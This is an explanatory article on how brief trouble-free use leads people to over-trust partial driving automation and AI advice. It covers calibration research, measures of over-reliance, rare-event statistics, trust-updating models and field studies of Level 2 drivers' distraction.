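# How brief good experience leads people to over-trust driver assistance and AI

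## What over-trust is and how it is measured

Over-trust means trusting an automated system more than its reliability in the situation justifies. People who over-trust a system usually check it too little and miss a failure. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, describes how the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Human-factors researchers first studied such errors in aircraft, ships and industrial plants, then in cars, and now also study them in people who take advice from AI systems or hand work over to them.

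In an invented but ordinary case, a driver collects a car with partial automation, which steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must keep supervising. She switches it on as she joins a motorway, and for the first ten minutes she holds the wheel firmly and keeps a foot near the brake. The car follows a long bend, slows behind a lorry and speeds up again. After half an hour her grip is loose. Nothing goes wrong in the first hour, and by the end of it she has read two messages on her phone and would rate her trust in the car at eight out of ten, up from five at the start.

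She has learned that the car copes with this road on a dry afternoon. She has not seen it encounter faded lane markings or a stopped vehicle just over a crest, and an hour is far too short to show how often it fails in such situations. Whether her rating of eight is too high depends on facts about the car that she did not learn from the drive.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the person then does, such as following the system's advice or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See distinguish the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude (here, trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (here, reliance) if circumstances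 allow.

Trust in automation does not always determine whether people rely on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because switching it on takes more time or effort than it saves. Another may doubt the controller but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own skill. So reliance may stay the same when trust changes, and it can also change for other reasons.

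Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, good calibration is the diagonal, over-trust is the region above it and distrust is the region below. Lee and See add two refinements that matter a good deal for cars, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A driver who rates her trust at eight in both sunshine and a snowstorm has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment rather than to the system as a whole. The speed control in our driver's car may deserve her eight while the steering deserves a five. Her trust could be right on average and still be much too high on the one bend where the lane markings run out.

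Lee and See also describe a loop that would explain how trust gets too high. People mostly have to use a system to learn about it, and trouble-free use raises their trust. They then tend to watch it less, so they may miss small faults that would have lowered their trust. Much of the evidence for this loop comes from simplified simulations of industrial plants, so its strength on real roads has to be measured separately.

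Over-reliance is the behavioural counterpart of over-trust. It means acting on a system's output, or leaving it unchecked, when the output is wrong or the system is beyond its limits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that over-reliance is a behaviour, regardless of what the person feels, and that it is typically unintentional. Over-trust and over-reliance can each occur without the other. A tired driver who has a low opinion of the car may still fail to watch it, and a driver who greatly overestimates the car may get home without meeting a situation it could not handle.

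### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

Reading a phone behind the wheel counts as over-reliance in a Level 2 car but as permitted use in a Level 3 car. The engineering body SAE International defines these levels on a scale of driving automation that runs from 0 to 5. Only the difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters here.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) classes partial automation as Level 2. At this level, the driver must supervise the system at all times and intervene whenever safety requires it, because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road. It may therefore give no warning when it reaches one. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, summarises the driver's role at Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions.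 The person in the seat need not supervise it, but must be ready to take over after a takeover request, a signal from the car telling the driver to resume control.

SAE International defines these roles by the design of the system and the instructions to the user, regardless of what the user does. A driver who stops watching a Level 2 car is still its driver and is neglecting that role, because her inattention does not make it a Level 3 car.

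### Why frequent acceptance proves little

Over-reliance can be observed only when the system is wrong, which rules out some of the most convenient measures. Suppose an AI system gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them, and two users each accept its advice 90 times.

| | Advice right (90 cases) | Advice wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | User A: 90; User B: 80 | User A: 0; User B: 10 |
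| User rejects | User A: 0; User B: 10 | User A: 10; User B: 0 |

Users A and B have identical acceptance rates, but A accepted all the good advice and none of the bad. B rejected ten good answers and accepted all ten wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of ten out of ten. We can't distinguish the two users by their acceptance rates, or by a trust questionnaire if both happened to like the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people deciding with AI help and reached the same conclusion. Eight of the studies reported how often users agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often users switched to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

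A user who agrees with wrong advice may have reached the same answer without it. Many experimenters therefore ask for the user's answer before showing the advice, then look at what happens when the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a correct initial answer to the AI's wrong one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also counts acceptance only when the person first disagreed with the AI, with separate rates for correct and incorrect advice.

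In a car, "accepting" means leaving the automation alone. Our driver left it alone for an hour and it was right throughout, so the right-hand column of her table is empty. Nobody could compute an over-reliance rate from her drive, even if they had filmed it carefully.

### The measures and their weaknesses

Rating scales are the easiest measure to use. Researchers ask people how much they trust a system, often several times in one session, so they can track how that trust changes. But a rating is evidence of over-trust only when compared with the system's actual reliability, and a single number combines trust in different functions and situations, which Lee and See want to keep separate. Questionnaires about a person's character are weaker evidence still. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures,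 while low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from the scale.

Measuring where drivers look comes closer to measuring behaviour. A camera aimed at the driver's face records the share of time her eyes are on the road and the length of each look away. It cannot show whether she took in what was in front of her. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge describes the same problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention. She remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

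Whether drivers have their hands on the wheel is an even weaker measure of attention. A sensor in the steering column registers force, which a resting hand can supply while the driver daydreams, and an attentive driver may have her hands in her lap. Secondary activity, such as phoning, eating or reading, is easier to interpret, since a driver who is reading is not watching the road. But drivers also do these things without automation, so a count is of little use unless it is compared with a count for the same people driving manually. It also misses drivers who look ahead while thinking about work.

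Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. It measures how quickly a driver can resume control, which is the right thing to measure for Level 3. It can mislead for Level 2, where drivers have to notice problems without an alert. A quick response may also be a poor one, because a driver who must act within seconds has very little information. By contrast, the control-room operators Bainbridge describes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Takeover time does not distinguish a well-judged swerve from a blind one made equally quickly.

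The most direct test of over-trust is a staged failure. On a test track or in a simulator, researchers let the automation steer towards an obstacle and count how many participants avoid it. Each person can be properly surprised only once and so yields little more than a single yes or no, which means the group has to be large before a difference means much. Participants may also feel safer on a closed track than they would in traffic. Some crashes may happen because the obstacle is hard to avoid rather than because of trust, so a comparison group without the automation, or with different instructions, is very useful.

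For AI advice, the equivalent is accepting wrong answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the fraction of cases with a wrong AI prediction in which the user first answers differently and then switches to that prediction. This measure is clear, but it requires the experimenter to know the correct answer. Asking people to answer first, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis did, probably also makes them think harder than they would in everyday use. Errors are also frequent in these tasks. The two AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* were right 71% and 64% of the time, so participants saw a wrong answer in roughly one of every three cases. Findings from such a task may not carry over to a system that fails once in a thousand uses.

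The measure is even harder to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may keep one paragraph of an answer and discard the next, or let an early suggestion shape a whole conversation without explicitly accepting it. They propose tracking how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final version and whether users check sources, alongside controlled studies with planted errors.

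### What a fall in checking can mean

Suppose the measurement is accurate and a driver does look at the road less after an hour than at the start. This has at least three possible explanations, and they have different implications.

She may be sensibly saving effort. If one look at the road takes effort *c*, the chance of a failure she would catch by looking is *p*, and missing it would cause harm *L*, then looking is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. When *p* is tiny, a person who looks less often is behaving reasonably, even though she will occasionally miss something. Lee and See report this view as "eutactic" monitoring, which balances the effort of checking against the probability of failure. For a car, *L* includes the deaths of other people, so even a very small *p* can justify looking often.

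Or her mind may have wandered, even though she knows that the car can miss a stopped vehicle, would say so if asked, and means to watch. In that case, her trust may be perfectly calibrated.

Or the driver may falsely believe that the car recognises stopped vehicles in every situation. She is capable of paying attention, but she looks at her phone because she sees no reason to watch the road.

A falling glance count is consistent with all of these explanations, which limits what video studies that follow drivers for weeks can establish on their own. The conditions in which drivers still check the road are better evidence. A driver who is economising looks up for rain or roadworks, whereas one with a false belief looks away calmly in just the conditions the system cannot handle, and gets factual questions about it wrong. The explanations can also combine. A driver may apply the cost rule correctly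 but over-trust the system because she guessed the value of *p* from one good hour. The distinction matters because a warning chime might help a driver whose mind has wandered but would do little for one who is sure the chime is needless.

### Bainbridge's irony

A more reliable system is harder to supervise because it gives its supervisor less to see. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for the rest. She argued that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. She drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators who rarely take control also lose their skill at it, and when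 they finally have to take over, something is probably already wrong and they need more skill than usual.

Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" is probably too strong as a general rule. A motorway offers more to look at than a steady dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to driving. Lee and See cite experiments in which people detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed many more when they had other work to do. The second result, which held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults, is more relevant to a driver with a phone within reach.

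*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields in which technology plays a critical role and found that the ironies Bainbridge described remained, even though the equipment had become faster and more reliable. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need human intervention, may be the ones whose operators need the most training.

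## How little a short run without failures shows

Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control, which controls a car's speed and following distance. Their trust in it levelled off after about three and a half hours of driving. A car that has made no mistakes by then could still fail every 70 minutes on average. A simple calculation gives this figure, as well as the number of hours a driver would need to tell a good system from a poor one.

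### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails on any one trial, such as one answer or one file edit. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce the run less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value satisfies

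(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it for *n* above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), as a reminder to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon who has cut no bile ducts in 100 operations may still have a true rate of 3 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, since 3/*n* is an upper bound rather than a best guess.

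An AI agent is a system that acts by itself, for example by editing files. Suppose a user checks 50 of an agent's actions and finds no errors. The upper bound on the agent's error rate is then 3/50, or 6%, and at that rate the next 50 actions would contain about three errors. Only checked actions count as trials, so if the user had checked just ten of the 50, the bound would be 26% (from the exact formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials).

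The same reasoning works for driving if we count hours instead of trials. If failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of λ ≈ 3/*T*. For 3.5 hours the bound is 0.86 failures an hour, or one every 70 minutes. The driver who rated her trust at eight after one good hour could not rule out an average of one failure every 20 minutes. To show with the same confidence that her car fails less than once in 10,000 hours, she would need 30,000 hours without a failure, which would take 82 years at an hour a day.

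These bounds are optimistic because they assume future trips will resemble past ones. She has driven only on a dry motorway, so her *n* for faded lane markings is zero and the rule gives no bound for them.

Suppose a driver knows that her car is one of two kinds. One fails every 100 hours on average and the other every 10,000 hours, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The table shows how her belief should change after a run without failures.

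| Hours without failure | Chance of this if the car fails every 100 hours | Chance if it fails every 10,000 hours | Her belief that she has the better car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 3.5 | 96.6% | 99.97% | 50.9% |
| 30 | 74.1% | 99.7% | 57.4% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 99.0% | 72.9% |
| 300 | 5.0% | 97.0% | 95.1% |

After 3.5 hours she has learned almost nothing about which kind of car she has, because both kinds nearly always run that long without failing. She would need about 300 hours to be 95% sure.

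### A model of how trust grows

People form trust differently, and *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) proposes a model of how they do it. The model represents trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a curve on that interval whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α stands for accumulated good experience and β for bad. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β).

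Each success adds a fixed weight *s* to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight *f* to β. The run below uses Guo and Yang's illustrative weights, *s* = 20 and *f* = 50, and an invented person who starts with α = 60 and β = 40.

| Experience so far | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 1 success | 80 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 5 successes | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |
| 10 successes | 260 | 40 | 0.87 |
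| 10 successes, then 1 failure | 260 | 90 | 0.74 |

In a run without failures, the first success raises trust by seven points out of 100 and the tenth by only one. One failure then removes much of the gain, and the person needs 17 more successes to get back to 87.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the researchers used that person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that and the other participants' data. The typical error was 0.07, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. Failures affected most participants' trust more than successes did. The model did not suit people whose trust swung up and down throughout, or the four who reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

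In this model, people can over-trust a system because they start with a high and firmly held belief in it. Someone who starts with α = 900 and β = 100 has a trust of 0.90. If the system then fails in three of its first ten uses, their trust falls only to 0.81, even though the system has worked just 70% of the time. If they had started with α = 90 and β = 10, which also gives a trust of 0.90, the same evidence would have lowered it to 0.59.

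A large success weight has a similar effect during a clean run. Ten successes took the invented person from 0.60 to 0.87, and with a success weight of 100 she would have reached 0.96. Yet ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. What the person counts as a trial matters too. A driver who counts every easy bend as a success collects hundreds in an hour, but none of those bends tests whether the car would stop for a stationary lorry.

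Over many trials, the starting belief stops affecting trust, which settles at *rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*), where *r* is the system's reliability. With the weights above and a reliability of 0.90, the trust of a person who sees every failure settles at 0.78. That is too low if we read trust as an estimate of reliability, which is a simplification. This agrees with earlier findings, cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. But if the person notices only one failure in five and counts the rest as successes, her trust settles at 0.95, above the true 0.90. Lee and See describe this loop, in which trust reduces checking and missed faults keep trust high.

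The model's main weakness is that it ignores order, so a failure yesterday counts the same as one last year. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared eight models using data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned the correct answer and judged how likely the aid was to be right next time. In each condition, a Beta model that weighted successes and failures equally fit best for at most 9% of the students who had a clear best model.

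A model with two running averages did best overall. In a running average, each new outcome moves the person's belief a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 (the aid was right) or 0 (it was wrong). Strickland and colleagues estimated that fraction at 1% to 4% for the slow average and 11% to 44% for the fast one. People mostly relied on the slow average and switched to the fast one when the two were far apart. Switching makes sense when a system's reliability can change suddenly, as it did in most of the conditions, but the model also did best in a condition where reliability stayed at 75%.

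Running averages are dangerous when failures are rare, because each success shrinks the expected failure rate by the same proportion. Someone who starts out expecting the aid to succeed 70% of the time, and moves that estimate 3% of the way to 100% after each success, would expect a failure rate of only 0.07% after 200 successes. A Beta model that weights every experience equally and starts with seven good ones and three bad ones would give 1.4%, twenty times higher. This extrapolates well beyond the experiments, where the aid was never more than 95% reliable for long, but it suggests how someone could come to dismiss the risk of a failure that hasn't happened yet.

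### Rare events learned from experience

Psychologists have studied the same problem with gambles. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half could press a button for each gamble to draw an outcome from it, as often as they liked, before choosing.

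In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The risky option was slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read a description of the options, 36% chose the risky one, compared with 72% of those who had learned about them by pressing buttons. The second group's choices depended heavily on which outcomes they happened to draw. All 12 students who had seen the big loss in less than 10% of their draws from the risky option chose that option, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least that often.

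The students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times for each pair of gambles, or about seven times per button. A 10% event fails to appear in seven presses 48% of the time. Across all six pairs, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability predicted. They also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. This further reduces the influence of a rare event, since it is unlikely to have happened recently.

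Fox and Hadar questioned whether this result shows a bias in judgement. They attributed it to sampling error, since people who happen not to see an event cannot be expected to give it its full weight. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes their explanation but argues that sampling error does not account for all of the underweighting. Sampling error alone would be enough to make a new driver underweight failures. If 100 people each drive a car that fails on average once every 100 hours, about 97 of them will finish their first 3.5 hours without a failure. They could reason well about their own experience and still have no example of the event they need to watch for. In the gambling experiment, "rare" meant a probability of 20% or less, so the shortage of examples would be much worse in a car.

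### Updating beliefs about AI

Bayes' rule gives the belief a person should reach from an earlier belief and new evidence, so researchers can compare it with what people actually come to believe. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) made this comparison in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants each used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks, with ten trials per task. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. On every trial, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

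Biswas and colleagues asked participants in advance what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong answer, to gauge how firmly they held their starting beliefs. The researchers used this to calculate how much each person's beliefs should change. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only by about half the calculated amount.

Someone who learns slowly keeps a mistaken starting belief for longer, and the starting beliefs in this experiment came partly from temperament. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation, participants' starting estimate of the AI's accuracy was about eight points higher. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy also started out more optimistic. Participants with higher estimates then handed the AI more decisions. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence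 in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, a 2025 experiment, also found that the automation's initial reliability had a lasting effect on trust, which did not follow later changes in reliability.

Participants also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. A final estimate ten points higher in one task was associated with a starting estimate three to four points higher in the next, even though the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. A user who knows that one system does both tasks has some reason to expect its accuracy in them to be related, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational. But the participants who had just finished the picture questions carried confidence over from a task where the AI was right 90% of the time to tasks where it was right 60% or 30% of the time.

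The half-speed figure is an average that includes many estimates people did not change. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of estimates stayed exactly the same after feedback. Across all the estimates, people moved 49% as far as Bayes' rule required, but among the estimates that changed, they moved 95% as far. The 95% figure probably overstates how well participants updated, because it leaves out every case in which they should have changed their estimate and did not. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly but left the slider where it was, because they rounded the change away or did not bother to report it.

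Participants who never changed an estimate in 30 trials were about 30 points off the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. The others started about as far off but finished 21 points off. Failing to update therefore left the first group with less accurate estimates, even though everyone saw the correct answer after every trial. Drivers and users of AI agents seldom get that feedback.

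### Reputation and visible competence

People usually have more evidence than a run without failures. A driver may know that thousands of people own the same car, and she can see how well it holds its lane. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much such knowledge can properly change an estimate of risk. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, which makes medical scans easier to read, and none has a serious reaction. From this result alone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. That bound is far too pessimistic if doctors know that the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients and expect the new one to be broadly similar. With that knowledge included, the bound falls to 0.11%.

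The Beta model can also account for reputation. *TIP* (2023) extends it to teams whose members tell one another how much they trust a robot. Each listener compares a colleague's reported trust with their own before updating it. The extended model assumes that these reports are truthful, which is a safer assumption for teammates than for advertisements.

High trust after a short drive can therefore be reasonable, but very little of it should come from the drive. If the driver was already 90% sure that her car fails once every 10,000 hours rather than once every 100, 3.5 hours without a failure should make her 90.3% sure, so she could reasonably have given the car a trust rating of eight before she set off.

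Her rise in trust from five to eight would make sense if she had chosen five because she feared the car would fail every half hour on average. A car that bad would get through 3.5 hours without a failure less than once in a thousand attempts, so a short drive is excellent evidence against it. But the drive would still give her no reason to stop watching for a failure that comes every 100 hours.

Seeing a task done well is good evidence of skill at that task. A human driver who steers smoothly can probably also notice a stopped lorry, but a car that steers smoothly may be bad at noticing one. Fluent writing may mislead users of an AI assistant in a similar way. Experiments on persuasive advice address this possibility.

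A Level 2 car's reputation for safety can mislead its driver. The car's safety record comes from driving that people supervised, and some of them will have braked or steered in time to prevent a crash. A low crash rate among attentive owners does not measure how often the car would have crashed if they had been reading their phones.

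## How drivers' monitoring declines over weeks

Drivers who trust an automated car more tend to check it less often. In one simulator experiment, 35 people worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself and cameras tracked their eyes. Those who reported more trust looked up less often, and a rise in trust during the session went with a fall in checking. In *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019) also found that the more people trusted the car, the less they watched the road and the more attention they gave to another task. Higher trust also went with lower skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal.

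These results don't establish whether trust or reduced checking came first, because each can reinforce the other, as in the loop that Lee and See describe. The 35 people were also in a highly automated car and had other work to do, so looking away was part of the experiment. Level 2 drivers have to keep watching, and several teams have put cameras in cars to find out whether they still do after a few weeks of commuting.

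### A month with Pilot Assist

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, ran a trial of Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system. They lent 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 Boston-area commuters for four weeks each. After about 90 minutes of training, participants used the car as they would their own. They could drive manually, switch on Pilot Assist, or use only adaptive cruise control (ACC), which controls speed and following distance but does not steer.

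In *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), trained analysts coded the video at one frame per second, marking whether the driver was handling a phone, working the car's controls, eating, drinking, grooming, reading or reaching for something. The researchers call these activities visual-manual distraction because they occupy the eyes and hands. The data cover 138.8 hours of driving on motorway-type roads at more than 25 miles per hour. The analysts coded activities rather than glances, so a driver who was only gazing at the scenery counted as undistracted.

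Volvo dealers updated the cars' software during routine maintenance in June 2017 and July 2018, without the researchers asking them to. Reagan and colleagues therefore divided the drivers into three groups. Ten drove before either update (group A), ten between the two (group B), and nine after both (group C). The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on visual-manual distraction.

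| Group and mode | Distracted, weeks 1–2 | Distracted, weeks 3–4 | Hours analysed (weeks 1–2, weeks 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 12.1% | 16.8% | 15.9, 13.6 |
| A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B, manual | 12.8% | 9.6% | 14.6, 9.2 |
| B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C, manual | 15.2% | 18.7% | 15.6, 17.1 |
| C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. By the last two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled and was higher than in manual driving. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month, roughly twice as much as in manual driving.

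The reversal in groups A and B is based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes in the last two weeks, so 24.7% of that time is about nine minutes. They spent nearly all of those nine minutes on eating, grooming and similar activities, in roughly two dozen episodes. The episodes averaged 22 seconds, but their lengths varied so much that a few long ones probably made up much of the total, and one driver could have shifted the group's figure.

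The mix of people using Pilot Assist may also have changed. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it cautiously and then stopped using it. If the more relaxed drivers kept using it, average distraction would have risen without any individual becoming less careful.

With ACC alone, the changes over the month were smaller. Distraction rose from 7.6% to 9.8% in group A and from 14.7% to 16.3% in group B, but fell slightly in group C. Drivers may relax more when the car also steers, but groups A and B used ACC so little that the evidence is only suggestive.

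### What "17 times as likely" means

According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the ten Volvo drivers (group A) were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. In the later analysis, they had both hands off for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two, about 12 times as much.

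In that analysis, 17 is an odds ratio that compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks, not the end of the month with the start. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In those two weeks, the group had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist, which gives odds of 6.2/93.8, or 0.066. When driving manually, they had both hands off 0.6% of the time, which gives odds of 0.006. The ratio of these odds is about 11.

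Reagan and colleagues report 17.4 for this comparison, presumably because their statistical model accounts for repeated observations of the same driver and so does not count every second equally. Their odds ratio for the change in Pilot Assist driving over the month is 9.55.

An odds ratio can be much larger than the change in how often something happens, especially when the behaviour is common. If drivers did something 20% of the time and the odds rose 17-fold, they would do it 81% of the time, only about four times as often. Hands-off driving was rare enough that odds and percentages give nearly the same ratio, so the larger problem here is uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 3.44 to 87.9. The 6.2% amounts to less than four minutes of driving, or about 20 episodes among ten people, and Group B's drivers almost never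 let go of the wheel.

The results for distraction are also uncertain. Between the first and second halves of the month, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 4.37 in group B (interval 1.20 to 15.8) and 3.28 in group A (interval 0.96 to 11.2). Group A's interval includes 1, which means no change, so its rise could be due to chance. The lower distraction with Pilot Assist at the start could also be due to chance, except for eating, grooming and similar activities, which were clearly less common in both groups. For phone manipulation with Pilot Assist in group A, the interval for the change runs from 0.04 to 1,065, which is too wide to show whether the odds rose or fell.

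IIHS also corrected its figures after it found errors in the video coding and the researchers recoded all the Volvo footage. Its original article reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to show disengagement after a month, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The correction notice raised these figures to 3 and 17 times but described both as changes since the start of the study, which is probably how the comparison with manual driving was dropped.

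### Why group C was distracted from the start

Better steering does not explain group C's behaviour well. After the June 2017 update, Pilot Assist steered almost continuously in places where it had previously stopped steering, such as tunnels, sharp curves and exits without lane lines. But group B's drivers also had that update, and at first they were distracted for only 7.4% of the time they used Pilot Assist.

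The July 2018 update, which only group C had, changed the warnings for drivers who let go of the wheel. It added a picture of two hands holding a wheel, a change to red, and repeated tones. None of these gives drivers an obvious reason to pick up a phone or adjust the car's settings, which made up most of group C's distraction.

Training is a more likely explanation. The researchers briefed groups A and B largely from Volvo's material, emphasising where Pilot Assist was meant to work and what it could not do. Their briefing for group C emphasised the benefits of using it, and a researcher demonstrated it on the road before the participant tried it.

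Group C also used Pilot Assist far more. In the driving that the researchers analysed, its drivers averaged two hours of use each over the first two weeks, compared with ten minutes in group A and 14 minutes in group B. If monitoring declines with hours of use, group C's drivers may have monitored carefully at first but become less careful within days, too soon for a comparison of two-week blocks to show the change. But people who trust a system more may also choose to use it more, and the briefing could have encouraged both trust and use.

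Group C's drivers don't seem to have been unusually careless. In their first two weeks of manual driving, they were distracted 15.2% of the time, only slightly more than the other drivers. Their commutes did differ, because the researchers had changed the recruitment rules to require at least 100 miles of motorway driving a week. Recruitment, training and software all differed for this group, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

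### Whether drivers relax because of the automation

Drivers may also become careless simply because they get used to a borrowed car and its cameras. Distraction in manual driving rose in groups A and C as well, by 4.7 and 3.5 percentage points. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) designed *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* to check for this. They gave 30 commuters near Salt Lake City, all new to partial automation, one of five car models for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers had to leave the automation off. The people coding the video first worked with part of their screens taped over so they could not see whether the automation was on.

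Secondary tasks, such as texting and using the radio, became more common over the weeks, but Cooper and colleagues did not find that this increase depended on automation. Texting was rare in the first week and much more common afterwards, as one would expect if drivers at first behaved better because they were being filmed.

On ordinary days, drivers did more secondary tasks with automation than when they chose to drive manually, but not significantly more than on days when they had to leave it off. A likely reason is that drivers tended to choose manual control in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they would have had less attention to spare for other tasks. Participants in the IIHS trial also chose when to drive manually, which could make Pilot Assist look worse in any comparison with manual driving. But this does not readily explain why distraction with Pilot Assist rose by 13 points in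 group A and 17 in group B. The stronger objection to those increases is that they are based on a small amount of driving.

Among the Utah drivers who received warnings from the car, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks. This increase mostly reflects how drivers held the wheel, which is a weak measure of their attention to the road. Of the 30 participants, 29 had a Tesla, Nissan or Volvo, which warned them when they put too little force on the steering wheel. The other had a Cadillac, which monitored the driver's eyes.

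### Attention on easy and difficult roads

The same 30 people also took a more direct test of attention before and after their weeks with the car. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a 2023 report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues taped a small vibrating device to each driver's forearm. It buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a button against the wheel as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention. These drivers averaged 354 milliseconds in a parked car and 450 on the road.

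| Road | Mode | First test | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight motorway | Manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Straight motorway | Partial automation | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Winding mountain motorway | Manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Winding mountain motorway | Partial automation | 483 ms | 479 ms |

At first, drivers on the straight road responded about 45 milliseconds more slowly with automation than without it. Strayer and colleagues take this to mean that the drivers were paying more attention to the driving, as people supervising an unfamiliar machine might. After six to eight weeks, the difference had shrunk to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but had barely changed on the mountain road, going from 48 to 45 milliseconds.

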